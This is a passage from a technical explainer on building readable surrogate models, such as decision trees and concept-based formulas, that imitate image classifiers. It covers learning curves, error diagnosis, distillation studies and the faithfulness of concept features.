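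Results from tabular data suggest that the number of inputs is a poor predictor of the accuracy gap. Liu and colleagues also fitted a ten-level tree to a network that predicts Connect Four outcomes from 42 features. The tree was 13.2 points less accurate than the network, compared with 12.7 points on MNIST. Frosst and Hinton's soft tree was 2.5 points less accurate than its network on MNIST, but a nine-level soft tree was 14.9 points less accurate than its teacher on a letter-recognition task with fewer than 20 numerical attributes.

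The loss in accuracy can differ widely even between tasks with almost the same number of inputs. In *Rectified Decision Trees*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) fitted single trees using predictions from an ensemble of 100 boosted trees. The single tree was less accurate than the ensemble by 0.4 points on a dataset with 14 features and by 7.6 points on one with 15. None of these comparisons is controlled, but they show that a large gap can occur with few inputs.

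The type of student also matters when the image size stays the same. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, but there are ten times as many classes. In *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs* (2026), a CIFAR-100 student 21.6 times smaller than its teacher was only 2.76 points less accurate.

A controlled experiment would keep the network's outputs, the number of labelled images and the surrogate's size limit fixed. For instance, a network could label 224 × 224 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and the builder could then fit the same type of surrogate to three versions of those photographs:

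- **Small:** each photograph reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.
- **Enlarged:** the small version enlarged to 224 × 224, which adds pixels but no detail.
- **Original:** the photograph as the network received it.

The network always labels the original, so the surrogate has to reproduce the same outputs each time. Comparing fidelity on the small and enlarged versions would measure the effect of pixel count, and comparing it on the enlarged and original versions would measure the effect of detail. To vary the difficulty, the builder could use a single version, merge the network's ten classes into two, such as animals and vehicles, and compare skill instead of raw agreement.

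As with the duplicated pixels earlier, an ordinary tree should do about equally well on the small and enlarged versions. It might even do better on the enlarged version than on the original, because each blurred pixel summarises its surroundings.

Researchers have run parts of this experiment on networks. *Discovering novel systemic biomarkers in photos of the external eye* (2022) shrank photographs of eyes to various sizes and enlarged them again before training, so that the network's architecture stayed the same. Performance on every task was stable down to 150 × 150 pixels and then began to fall, but for detecting low haemoglobin even 5 × 5 pixels gave better results than the baseline, probably because much of the information was in the overall colour. The eye study varied detail at a fixed pixel count, while Pope and colleagues' resizing experiment varied pixel count without adding detail.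 Neither used a readable surrogate, and no published version of the experiment appears to have used one.

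## Using the learning curve to decide whether more samples will help

Liu and colleagues' MNIST trees all learned from the same 55,000 images, so their results don't show whether more images would have helped. To investigate this, a builder can fit the surrogate on samples of several sizes and plot its learning curve, which is fidelity against the number of labelled images. The smaller samples can be subsets of the largest, so training takes no extra queries.

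### Measuring the curve

1. Set aside test photographs from the source on which the surrogate has to perform. If the queries came from somewhere else, such as an image generator, set aside some of those images too.
2. Choose at least three sample sizes, each four times the one before, ending with all the labelled images.
3. At each size, fit the surrogate to several random subsets and average the results. Keep the size limit and the fitting settings the same throughout.
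4. Record fidelity on the images used for fitting and on each set of test images.
5. If there are enough sizes, fit a curve to all but the largest and check how well it predicts the largest before extrapolating any further.

The last step follows *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review that treats extrapolation as a prediction problem in its own right, with its own risk of overfitting. The review also recommends considering formulas in which some error remains however large the sample. A common one is

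error(n) = α + η·n^γ,

where α is the error that remains with unlimited samples, η sets the size of the removable error, and γ is a negative exponent. Statistical theory typically gives γ = −0.5, which means that four times as many samples halve the removable part.

*Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested this formula on 16 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. Fitted to results with 25 to 200 images per class, the formula predicted the error at 400 images per class to within about 0.85 percentage points. The paper's curves measured error against the true labels, but a builder can fit the same formula to disagreement with f, or to 1 − R².

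### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a builder obtains these results for a surrogate of fixed size.

| Labelled images | R² on fitted images | R² on unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 40,000 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 160,000 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

On unseen images, the first quadrupling added 0.06 and the next added 0.03. If the gains keep halving, the remaining ones are 0.015, 0.0075 and so on, which add up to 0.03. The curve therefore levels off near 0.64, and its formula is

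R² = 0.64 − 12/√n.

With 640,000 images, the surrogate would reach 0.625. Reaching 0.63, a gain of 0.02 over the current level, would take 1.44 million images, nine times as many as the builder has now. When γ is −0.5, the total remaining gain equals the gain from the last quadrupling of the sample, so a builder can estimate the ceiling by adding that gain to the current level, without fitting a curve.

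The ceiling is much less certain than the next step. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the three results and γ is unknown, the estimated ceiling is

y₃ + (y₃ − y₂)² / [(y₂ − y₁) − (y₃ − y₂)].

This gives a ceiling of 0.64 for the results above. But if the middle result had been 0.57 instead of 0.58, the ceiling would be 0.77, and at 0.59 it would be 0.62. Setting γ to −0.5 and fitting a line to the three points narrows this range to 0.635–0.645, though that precision comes from assuming γ rather than estimating it from the data.

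When Hoiem and colleagues repeatedly resampled four points on one network's curve, the estimates of α again varied widely, but the fitted curves extrapolated well to four times the largest sample. A builder deciding whether to quadruple the number of queries mainly needs that extrapolation, so the uncertainty in α matters less.

The results on the fitted images provide a second check. If the fitting algorithm finds the best surrogate for its sample, that surrogate matches f on the sample at least as well as the ideal surrogate does. On new images, it matches f no better than the ideal surrogate does. On average, the ceiling therefore lies between the two columns, here between 0.61 and 0.67. If the algorithm misses the best surrogate for its sample, the ceiling could be higher than both values.

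### Slow and irregular curves

A learning curve can be nearly flat even when the surrogate is far from its ceiling. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) notes that the exponent is small in high-dimensional problems, so doubling the sample gains little. Suppose the error (1 − R²) starts at 0.48 with 10,000 images and shrinks as n^(−1/26), with no floor. The next two quadruplings then raise R² from 0.52 to 0.545 and 0.569. These gains are small but nearly equal, whereas near a ceiling each would be clearly smaller than the last. With an exponent of −1/784, each quadrupling would add less than 0.001, and nobody could tell that curve from a flat one using only R² on unseen images.

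Fidelity on the fitted images helps distinguish a surrogate that is improving slowly from one that has reached its ceiling. A nearest-neighbour surrogate improves very slowly on new images but reproduces f exactly on the images it has stored. A ten-level tree at its ceiling does about equally badly on fitted and new images.

Some curves also fall before they rise, or stay flat and then change abruptly. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves on standard classification datasets, contains more of these irregular curves than earlier work had suggested. Linear surrogates can produce an irregular curve when there are barely more images than weights. For example, a formula with one weight per MNIST pixel has 784 weights, so a test at 800 images would be misleading. The smallest sample should be several times the number of weights.

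### Matching the pattern to a cause

The next table gives three illustrative patterns, with fidelity measured as top-1 agreement at the largest sample size.

| Fitted images | New images, same source as the queries | New photographs, target source | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 71% | 70% | Estimation error |
| 63% | 62% | 61% | Approximation or search error |
| 91% | 90% | 55% | Distribution mismatch |

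A large gap between the surrogate's fidelity on fitted images and on new ones points to estimation error, so more queries should help. But the gap is larger than the fidelity the builder can gain on new images, because more data also lowers fidelity on the fitted ones. In the worked example, the gap at 160,000 images was 0.06, but unlimited queries would raise fidelity on new images by only 0.03.

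If both curves are low, flat and close together, the surrogate fails even on the images it was trained on. More queries of the same kind will help little, so the builder has to change the surrogate, its inputs or the fitting algorithm.

A surrogate that does well on images like those it was trained on but badly on the target photographs probably learned from the wrong population. Marton and colleagues' credit card tree showed this pattern. It may instead be that f is harder to imitate on photographs. To check, the builder can use f to label some photographs from the target source and fit a second surrogate to them, with the same number of training images as the first. If the second surrogate does much better on the target photographs, the source of the first one's queries caused the poor results.

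Real results often mix these patterns. A surrogate with 80% agreement on fitted images and 65% on new ones has a clear shortage of data and also a problem that more data will not solve.

### Separating approximation error from search error

To test whether the size limit is the main problem, the builder can fit a larger surrogate, such as a 14-level tree in place of a ten-level one, even if nobody would read it. If fidelity on the fitted images rises a lot, the limit was probably the main problem, although a larger tree can also help a greedy algorithm make up for poor early splits. The limit probably wasn't the main problem if fidelity hardly changes. The builder should also check fidelity on the new images, since a large enough tree can memorise its sample.

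Fitting the surrogate with a better algorithm at the same size limit is a cleaner test of search error. Because the data and size limit are unchanged, any improvement on the fitted images must come from the search. Least squares already finds the best weights for a linear surrogate on its sample, so the search cannot be improved, and low, flat curves point to approximation error.

Trees are harder because, as *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes, finding the optimal tree is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Exact algorithms exist, and Vidal and Ferry point out that they can fit surrogates if the builder replaces the true labels with f's outputs. An exact search over ten levels and hundreds of pixels will usually be too slow, but a builder could compare exact and greedy trees with three or four levels and a short list of candidate pixels.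 A large difference would be a reason to distrust the greedy algorithm at ten levels as well.

A planted test can reveal search error without an exact solver. The builder creates a ten-level tree with random splits, uses it in place of f to label the photographs, and runs the fitting algorithm on those labels. Because a perfect surrogate exists, any disagreement between the fitted tree and the labels on the images used for fitting is search error. The result applies only to the planted tree, but an algorithm that cannot find a matching ten-level tree when one exists is unlikely to be finding the best one for f.

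### Identical students and teachers

In experiments similar to a planted test, Stanton and colleagues trained a student neural network to imitate a teacher with exactly the same architecture. The approximation error is zero because a student with the teacher's weights would match it perfectly.

The method worked on MNIST. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained on only 200 images so that it would make plenty of mistakes, and it was 84% to 86% accurate. The student learned from the teacher's outputs on 60,000 MNIST images and up to 697,932 extra images of handwritten characters. With enough of these extra images, it agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images, so it must have copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

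On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, agreement on test images rose as Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images from a generator, but it stayed below 80%. Agreement on the training images fell to 95% with 50,000 synthetic images. The researchers conclude that optimisation is a key reason for the poor match, because a student that fails to match its teacher on the training images can hardly be expected to match it everywhere.

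That explains only part of this result. A gap of at least 15 points between training and test images also suggests estimation error, or a difference between the training images and new photographs. The evidence for search error is stronger in their simpler experiment with ResNet-20, a 20-layer network. After the usual 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images, and similar students agreed on about 77% of test images. This gap is too small for a shortage of data to be the main cause of the disagreement. Training for 5,000 passes raised agreement on the training images to only 83.3%, and switching to Adam, another common optimiser, lowered it.

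They then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture or less, training still ended in a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. A perfect solution existed, but the optimiser reached it only when it started nearby. Starting from the teacher's weights from before its training did not help, as agreement on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a random start.

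Another experiment tested whether different training images would help a student, a single ResNet-56 network, match a teacher made of five. With ordinary crops and flips, the student agreed with the teacher on 84.5% of test images. The best alternative, blending pairs of images and having the teacher label each blend, raised agreement to 86%. Adding random noise or photographs of house numbers lowered it. The student's limited capacity was probably not the main obstacle, because a deeper student improved agreement by at most two or three percentage points.

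These percentages do not apply to readable surrogates, which have far fewer parameters and often use greedy algorithms. Their learning curves can also flatten below 100% even when a perfect surrogate exists.

### Checking that the surrogate imitates this particular model

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so a rising learning curve may partly reflect the student's growing accuracy. To check for this, Stanton and colleagues trained a second teacher separately, distilled a student from it by the same procedure, and measured how often that student agreed with the first teacher. In many cases, it did so nearly as often as the first teacher's own student.

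Someone with f's training data can test how much of a surrogate g's agreement with f is specific to f. They train a second network f′ on the same task, fit a surrogate g′ to f′, and compare how often g and g′ agree with f. If g agrees on 86% of images and g′ on 85%, only about one point of g's agreement is specific to f, and g mostly describes what any good network does on the task.

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* used controls of this kind on a larger scale, with more than 4,000 models and seven datasets of images, sound and text. One control was a network with the same starting weights as the teacher but a different order of training data. Another was a student trained with equal probabilities for every class in place of the teacher's outputs. Real students were often only marginally more similar to their teachers than these controls were. Where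 the difference was substantial, it tended to be largest on images that the teacher got wrong.

The paper treats this copying of mistakes as a safety concern, but in a surrogate it is desirable. Agreement on f's mistakes is also more informative than overall agreement, because accuracy alone can't produce it. A builder who has true labels can plot a separate learning curve for the images that f misclassifies.

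### Measured curves for neural networks

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports top-1 agreement at three query counts. The student neural networks learned only from the labelled images.

| Image set | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |

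For the house numbers, the three-point formula gives a ceiling of about 99%. For CIFAR-10 it gives 113%, which is impossible. The CIFAR-10 curve was still rising too steeply at 4,000 queries to estimate its ceiling, so it makes sense to collect more labels and measure again. On ImageNet, raising the number of queries from about 130,000 to 1.3 million increased a looser measure of agreement, based on the top five classes, from 84.2% to 94.6% for a 50-layer student. These two measurements show that more data helped, but the formula needs a third to estimate a ceiling.

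*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, by Lanzillotta and colleagues, extends the curve to much larger samples. They used a collection of about six million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10, trained teachers on 60,000 of them, and gave students between 2% and 20 times that number, up to 1.2 million images. As the sample grew, agreement on training and test images converged to the same value, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the rate in the worked example.

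The curves met below 100% agreement for every combination of networks, including those where the student was much larger than its teacher. By the patterns above, the remaining disagreement was approximation or search error. Search error probably played a large part, since changing only the temperature, which controls how evenly the teacher's probabilities are spread across the classes, strongly affected agreement on the training images.

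Lanzillotta and colleagues warn that they did not tune the training settings in this experiment and that the settings were especially poor for the small networks, so better settings might have raised the ceiling. Someone building a surrogate therefore has reason to repeat the largest fit with different settings before attributing the ceiling to the format.

In their other experiments, students trained on the teacher's full probabilities became more accurate than students trained only on its top class, especially with small samples. If f returns probabilities, the builder should store them, even if the final measure is top-1 agreement, because they may make each query more useful.

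### Stable tests after fidelity levels off

More samples can still be worthwhile after fidelity has stopped rising, because they also make a tree's tests more reproducible, as Bastani and colleagues found with their diabetes trees.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, demonstrated this with a random forest trained on simulated data with five features. They built five-layer trees from the forest's predictions on generated inputs, with a limit of 10,000, 100,000 or a million inputs per split. Average agreement with the forest was about 95%, and the higher limits did not improve it significantly. But when they built 100 trees from the same forest at each limit, the trees' structure varied at the two lower limits and was identical across all 100 trees at the million-input limit.

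Their algorithm decides at each split whether it has enough inputs. It compares the best test with its rivals and estimates the chance that a fresh sample would favour one of them. If that chance is too high, it generates more inputs. Suppose the best test leads a rival by z standard errors with n inputs, and the builder wants a lead of z*. The number required is about

n·(z*/z)².

If the lead is 0.5 with 10,000 inputs, reaching a target of 1.28 takes about 66,000 inputs. That target leaves a 10% chance of a different choice. Halving the difference in quality between two tests quadruples the number of inputs needed.

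This could require many samples for images, because neighbouring pixels are so similar that tests on them are almost equally good. Even on a questionnaire with 88 questions, Zhou and colleagues obtained the most common tree in only 86 of 100 repetitions, using up to 500,000 generated records per split.

Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, prove that if one split is strictly the best and the inputs are uniformly random, a greedy algorithm's choice of split converges as the number of samples grows. They also derive a convergence rate of 1/n for the threshold, but the proof treats f as a function of one feature, with the others averaged out. In a finite sample, the other features add noise, so convergence is probably slower in practice.

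Their algorithm fits each important split about 100 times on fresh samples and keeps the most common choice. This prevents a small change near the top of the tree from altering everything below it. In a simulation with two inputs and nine splits, eight splits used the same input every time, and the ninth did so 97% of the time. Lu and Lee found 60,000 samples sufficient for problems with fewer than about 20 continuous features and expect larger problems to need more. With images, a builder would have to draw the repeated samples from real photographs instead of generating them at random.

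If two splits are exactly equally good, no number of samples will settle the choice between them. Lu and Lee consider such ties rare and harmless. Ties are common in images enlarged by copying pixels, because every copy gives the same test, but choosing a different copy doesn't change the tree's answers or, in any important way, its meaning. Near-ties between distant pixels are more of a problem, because a reader might conclude that f relies on the chosen position. To detect them, the builder can refit the tree on ten different subsets of the photographs and count how often each test near the top recurs.

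## Replacing pixels with fewer, more meaningful features

When a surrogate's learning curve is low and flat, the builder can keep the surrogate global but change its inputs. A short tree that tests for stripes and wheels may succeed where a short tree on pixels fails, because each of those features summarises many pixels. Fewer inputs also reduce estimation error. If the best linear surrogate explains half the variance of f's output, then by the earlier formula, reducing the expected extra error to 0.01 takes 7.7 million images with 150,528 pixel values, but about 1,500 with 30 features. However, the builder has to obtain the features and check what they mean, and the features may leave out something that f uses.

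### Selecting a few of the original inputs

The simplest option is to keep only the inputs that affect f's output most. *Interpreting Black-box Machine Learning Models for high-dimensional Datasets* (Karim et al., 2022) ranks a network's inputs, partly by how much its predictions change when each input changes, and then trains a decision tree on the top k. Rules from these trees agreed with the network on 86% to 91% of test examples. Agreement was highest on the dataset with the most inputs, 20,531 measurements of gene activity. The method trains the trees on the true labels, so fitting them to the network's outputs instead might increase agreement.

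The four datasets cover gene activity, wireless signals, medical symptoms and forest maps, and none contains photographs. In a table of gene activity, column 412 always holds the same gene's activity, but the pixel at row 60, column 80 of a photograph may show a dog's ear in one picture and sky in the next. A pixel position keeps its meaning only when the scene hardly moves, as with a mounted camera or carefully aligned medical scans.

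Selecting pixels also can't lower the approximation error. A ten-level tree with access to every pixel could already use the selected ones, so the best tree on the selection is never better than the best tree on the full image. Selection can still reduce estimation and search error, because fewer candidate tests mean fewer chance patterns and an easier search. Lowering the approximation error takes new features that combine many pixels. (Superpixels combine pixels too, but each image has its own set, so they can't serve as the columns of a global table.)

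### Trees on a network's internal features

A trained network already computes features that combine many pixels. Someone with access to its internals can split it into an encoder e, which turns an image into a list of feature values, and a classifier h, which turns those values into a class:

f(x) = h(e(x)).

They then fit a tree t that imitates h, and the surrogate is g(x) = t(e(x)). Ordinary queries are not enough for this because they return only f's final output.

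In *Visualizing Surrogate Decision Trees of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jia, Lin and colleagues present CNN2DT, a system built on this principle. Their slides describe a tree for VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The network was 89.5% accurate, and the tree's fidelity was 75%.

One test in such a tree asks whether the output of neuron 28 is at most 46.56, which a reader can't interpret without knowing what neuron 28 responds to. To name the neurons, Jia and colleagues used photographs in which people had outlined parts such as eyes, ears and muzzles. For each neuron and part, they divided the area where the neuron's active region and the outlined part overlap by the total area the two cover, then named the neuron after the part with the highest ratio. The best match can still be poor, since a neuron with a ratio of 0.08 for eyes and 0.05 for muzzles is named "eye".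 Jia and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons respond to several things, others have no clear meaning, and the names depend on the collection of outlined photographs.

Where the builder splits the network strongly affects the size of the tree. Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, trained MNIST networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units. For each layer, they recorded only whether each unit was on or off, and fitted a tree with no depth limit to these patterns. The next table gives averages over three networks.

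| Hidden layer | Tests in the tree | Tree's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 5 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 10 | 9 | 97.81% |

The tree for layer 10 has nine tests, the fewest that can distinguish ten classes. Mouton and Davel report accuracy instead of agreement, but their networks of this width were at least 97.8% accurate, so this tree and its network must agree on at least 95.6% of test images.

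However, the tree for layer 10 explains very little of the network's computation. The 55,000 training images produce 54,739 different on/off patterns in the first layer and only 196 in the tenth. By the tenth layer, the network has nearly finished sorting the images by class, and the tree's nine tests mostly describe how to convert the result into a class label. A tree for the first layer covers more of the computation, but its 4,682 tests are too many for a person to follow.

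In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024) got small, accurate trees for a harder task. They used VGG16 on 16 ImageNet classes and took 8,192 features from its last convolutional layer. Each test in their trees compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and a penalty sets most of the weights to zero. Their algorithm starts with a complete tree of random tests and improves them, rather than growing the tree greedily.

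The network's test error was 6.79%, and a tree with 19 tests and 1,366 features had an error of 7.90%. These error rates mean that the two must agree on between 85.3% and 98.9% of images, and Hada and colleagues report that they agreed on almost all of them. A smaller tree, with one leaf per class, had 15 tests, 408 features and an error of 9.56%. Each of its tests still combines an average of at least 27 unnamed features, so the tree's overall structure is easier to read than its individual tests.

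The tree grouped classes more by their usual surroundings than by the objects themselves. It placed container ships and speedboats near killer whales and coral reefs, but put goldfish, which the training images show in bowls, far from sea life. Hada and colleagues suggest that the network may therefore misclassify an object against an unusual background, such as a bald eagle on a road.

### When a small tree can be recovered from a network

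Access to internal features can also make it easier to find a tree that tests the original inputs. In *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024), the main theorem gives conditions under which an algorithm can do this efficiently. It makes three assumptions:

- The inputs are d bits, each 0 or 1.
- The network computes the same function as some tree with s nodes and depth r, although nobody has written that tree down.
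- The network's internal values encode each step of the tree linearly.

To state the last assumption exactly, let φ(x) be the list of m internal values for input x. For each path from the root to any node, let q(x) be 1 if x passes every test on the path and 0 otherwise. There must be a list of weights w, of length at most τ, such that

w · φ(x) = q(x) for every input x.

This assumption helps because an algorithm can check whether φ encodes a candidate path without knowing the rest of the tree. In the earlier example of two matching pixels, a greedy algorithm fails because testing one pixel alone does not help to predict the answer. But if φ linearly encodes "the first pixel is bright", an algorithm that checks φ has evidence that this test belongs in the tree.

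If every combination of input bits is equally likely, the algorithm finds an equivalent tree with s nodes in time polynomial in d, s, τ, m and the maximum length of φ(x). For other distributions, the time and the number of samples are polynomial in 2^r instead of s. The best earlier method, which used only queries, took time that grew faster than any polynomial in s.

The theorem addresses search error but can't lower the approximation error of a pixel tree, because the recovered tree still tests input bits, which in an image are pixels. The "mostly light" classifier, for example, doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, since no small tree computes it. Boix-Adserà recovered trees from networks trained to compute trees, but notes that many networks compute functions no small tree can match, and expects richer types of surrogate to suit these networks better.

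Another of Boix-Adserà's theorems shows that if surrogates of the chosen kind can match every model in a class as closely as desired, the number of samples needed is on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε, however many possible surrogates there are. For an error of five percentage points (ε = 0.05) and a 95% chance of success (δ = 0.05), that is about 60, ignoring a constant factor. The earlier bound for a ten-level tree that matches f perfectly was 151,000 queries. Fewer samples are needed here because the algorithm can inspect f itself and uses samples only to learn which inputs are common. But the theorem does not provide a fast algorithm, and it does not apply when even the best readable surrogate is often wrong.

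### Concepts as features

A concept is a feature that people can name and score on any image, such as "striped". In *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*, Soilis (2020) used heat maps to mark the regions of each image that most affected the model's prediction, and annotators supplied the scores by describing what they saw there, such as "long hair" or "white bag". The descriptions became a table with one row per image and one column per feature, which Soilis analysed with statistical tests, rule mining and decision trees. Readers can use the table to check combinations of features, such as whether the model associates images showing a white bag but no long hair with men.

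About 100 annotated images were enough to find the features most strongly linked to the model's predictions, but the results for weak links were less reliable. The method's practical use as a surrogate is limited because its tree can't classify a new photograph until a person has described it. The descriptions may also contain hints about the model's prediction, because the heat map depends on that prediction.

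Automatic methods avoid the annotation by finding concepts as directions in the network's internal values, but people then have to work out what each direction means. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested seven such methods on a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects, with five concepts per class. Their surrogate computes each class's output as the sum of that class's concept scores, weighted by the importance the method gives each concept. They measured top-1 agreement and a probability error, which is the average share of probability that the surrogate places on different classes than f does. The next table covers five of the methods.

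| Method for finding concepts | Top-1 agreement | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

The last four methods have almost perfect top-1 agreement with the network, but even the sparse autoencoder's surrogate misplaced about a fifth of the probability on average. A further test showed that top-1 agreement is a poor measure of accuracy here. Kumar and Ahuja started with the network's own final layer, which is a perfect explanation of itself, and replaced the importance weights with random numbers. Agreement was still 97.5%, but the probability error rose from 0 to 0.862.

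These surrogates, like the small trees for layer 10, imitate only the network's last layer. They also use the importance weights as given, so a linear formula fitted to f's outputs on the same concepts might match f more closely. However, ICE, MCD and HU-MCD include a remainder that no user can interpret, which may account for some of their fidelity.

### What a concept list leaves out

A list of concepts is incomplete if f uses information that the concept scores do not contain. Suppose a list includes "wings" and "sky" but nothing that distinguishes military from civilian aircraft. Among photographs with the same scores, f might classify 60% as airliners and 40% as warplanes. A surrogate must give them all the same label, so it can match f on at most 60% of them.

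For a numerical output, let c(x) be the list of scores for image x. Every surrogate that uses only these scores satisfies

R² ≤ 1 − E[Var(f(x) | c(x))] / Var(f(x)).

The numerator is the variance of f's output among images with identical scores, averaged over all images. Neither more queries nor a larger tree can remove this part of the approximation error, because the scores lack the information needed to tell those images apart. A large enough pixel tree, by contrast, can reproduce f exactly.

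The builder can check whether the feature list or the tree is the problem by fitting a large, flexible model, such as a random forest, to the same scores. If the forest agrees with f on 90% of new photographs and the readable tree on only 70%, most of the loss comes from the tree's form, size or fitting. If the forest also stays near 70% as the sample grows, the list is probably incomplete. Comparing photographs that have nearly the same scores but different outputs from f can then suggest which features to add.

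Adding automatically discovered concepts doesn't always help. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. The other methods improved little, got worse or fluctuated.

### High fidelity from meaningless concepts

Even a surrogate that matches f perfectly may use concept scores that do not measure what their names suggest. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove a result that shows this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*.

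1. Suppose the network's internal values for an image, written a, always lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Then a = Uz, where U is a fixed matrix and z is a list of m numbers.
2. Draw a random matrix P with at least m rows and compute the scores c = Pa. Each score is a random mixture of internal values, so it has no meaning.
3. The scores still determine the internal values, because a = U(PU)⁺c, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse.
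4. If the network's last layer computes Wa, the linear formula WU(PU)⁺c gives exactly the same output.

If a network's 512 internal values vary in only 40 dimensions, a linear surrogate can achieve perfect fidelity using 40 random scores. Its builder could mislabel those scores "striped", "furry" and so on without lowering the measured fidelity. Real networks satisfy the assumption only approximately, but Schmalwasser and colleagues confirm experimentally that models with random concepts can be about as accurate as models with real ones.

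Real concept scores can go wrong in two ways. First, the scorer may learn from a separate collection of images that look different from the photographs f classifies. A scorer that has learned "striped" from fabric samples may miss stripes on a zebra. If the builder finds that a simple classifier can tell the two collections apart, that is a warning sign. Second, the concept labels may come from a vision-language model, which matches images with text and can make systematic mistakes. Random labelling mistakes can cancel out, but systematic ones do not. If the model always labels "sky" and "clouds" together, the scorer learns to treat them as one concept.

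### Surrogates with built-in symmetries

A surrogate's builder can also design features that respond to a pattern wherever it appears. Colombini and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models*, did this for MNIST using small square cutouts from training images. The surrogate finds the best match for each cutout anywhere in a new image, and a linear formula combines the match scores into a class. Shifting the digit doesn't change the scores, as long as pixels that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.

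They also derive a lower bound on the error of surrogates without this symmetry. Suppose f always gives an image and its shifted copy the same class. If g gives them different classes, it must disagree with f on at least one of the two. Averaging over all images and shifts gives

D(g) ≥ ½ × (share of image–shift pairs for which g changes its answer).

(This average requires dividing by the number of images, which the published formula omits.) If g changes its answer for 40% of the pairs, it disagrees with f on at least 20% of the images. Calculating the bound takes no queries if the builder already knows that f ignores shifts. But the bound assumes that every shifted copy is as common as the original, which is not true of centred digits.

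A model with 170 cutouts and 1,710 weights was 95.3% accurate, compared with 91.8% for a simple pixel model with 7,850 weights and 97.8% for the convolutional network. Colombini and colleagues report fidelity to the network of 92.4% for the cutout model and 90.9% for the pixel model. But the accuracies imply that the cutout model agrees with the network on 93.1% to 97.5% of images and the pixel model on 89.6% to 94.0%, so the 92.4% can't come from the same test images as the accuracies. Both models learned from the true labels, so neither is strictly a surrogate. The cutout model probably matches the network better with fewer weights, but a reader would have to study 170 small pictures as well as the weights.

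### The unexplained encoder

The main objection to all surrogates built on internal features or automatic concept scores is that they don't explain how the network gets from pixels to those features. If a tree's first test is "striped", the reader still doesn't know how the network detects stripes, or whether it detects them at all. The objection is strongest when the features come from the last layers, because the network has done most of its processing by then.

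Still, a feature can support useful claims if someone has tested it. Hada and colleagues set to zero the 83% of VGG16's features that their larger tree did not use, and the network's predictions hardly changed. By altering about 200 of the features the tree did use, they could make the network assign nearly every image to a class of their choice. These results are evidence about the network itself, not just the tree. Similarly, if a surrogate suggests that f classifies huskies as wolves when there is snow, a researcher can test the claim on photographs of huskies with and without snow. The researcher does not need to know how the network detects snow, but someone must check that "snow" is the right name for the feature.

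A builder should therefore report both how often g disagrees with f and how often the feature scores disagree with human labels. Two further comparisons help connect these error rates, as in this invented example.

| Comparison | Photographs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| g, using automatic scores, against f | 2,000 | 88% agreement |
| Automatic "striped" score against human labels | 500 | finds 80% of striped images; 75% of the images it marks are striped |
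| g, using human labels instead of scores, against f | 500 | 71% agreement |
| Surrogate refitted to random scores, against f | 2,000 | 84% agreement |

The "striped" result has two parts because always answering "no" is highly accurate when a concept is rare. The fall from 88% to 71% is much larger than the sampling margin of about six points for 500 images, which suggests that g relies on something in the scores other than the named concepts. Random scores do almost as well, as the last row shows, which supports this interpretation. The 88% agreement in this example is real, but the tree does not show that f relies on stripes.

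## Explaining a smaller region of image space

A builder who can't find features that make f simple to describe can instead have the surrogate imitate f on a smaller region of image space. The region might be one photograph and altered copies of it, or all photographs of a certain kind. A simple formula can match f much better there, but it no longer describes the whole model.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

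A curve with one input shows how much fidelity a smaller region can add. Let f(x) = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best single line has an R² of 0, as with Eshbaugh's symmetrical curve. If the builder divides the range into k equal parts and fits a line to each, then

R² = 1 − 1/k⁴.

Two lines explain 93.75% of the variance and three explain 98.8%. But with two lines, one slopes down and the other up, so neither describes f as a whole.

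Poyiadzi and colleagues describe several ways to manage this trade-off. For instance, a builder can fix the region and the number of weights and maximize fidelity, or set a minimum fidelity and measure how complexity must grow with coverage. They recommend fitting surrogates to regions of many sizes instead of assuming one size is right. In one test with two inputs, they fitted 500 linear surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh sample of 200 points. The surrogates varied slightly more from sample to sample as the radius grew. Poyiadzi and colleagues expect problems with many inputs to need larger samples.

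### Masking parts of one photograph

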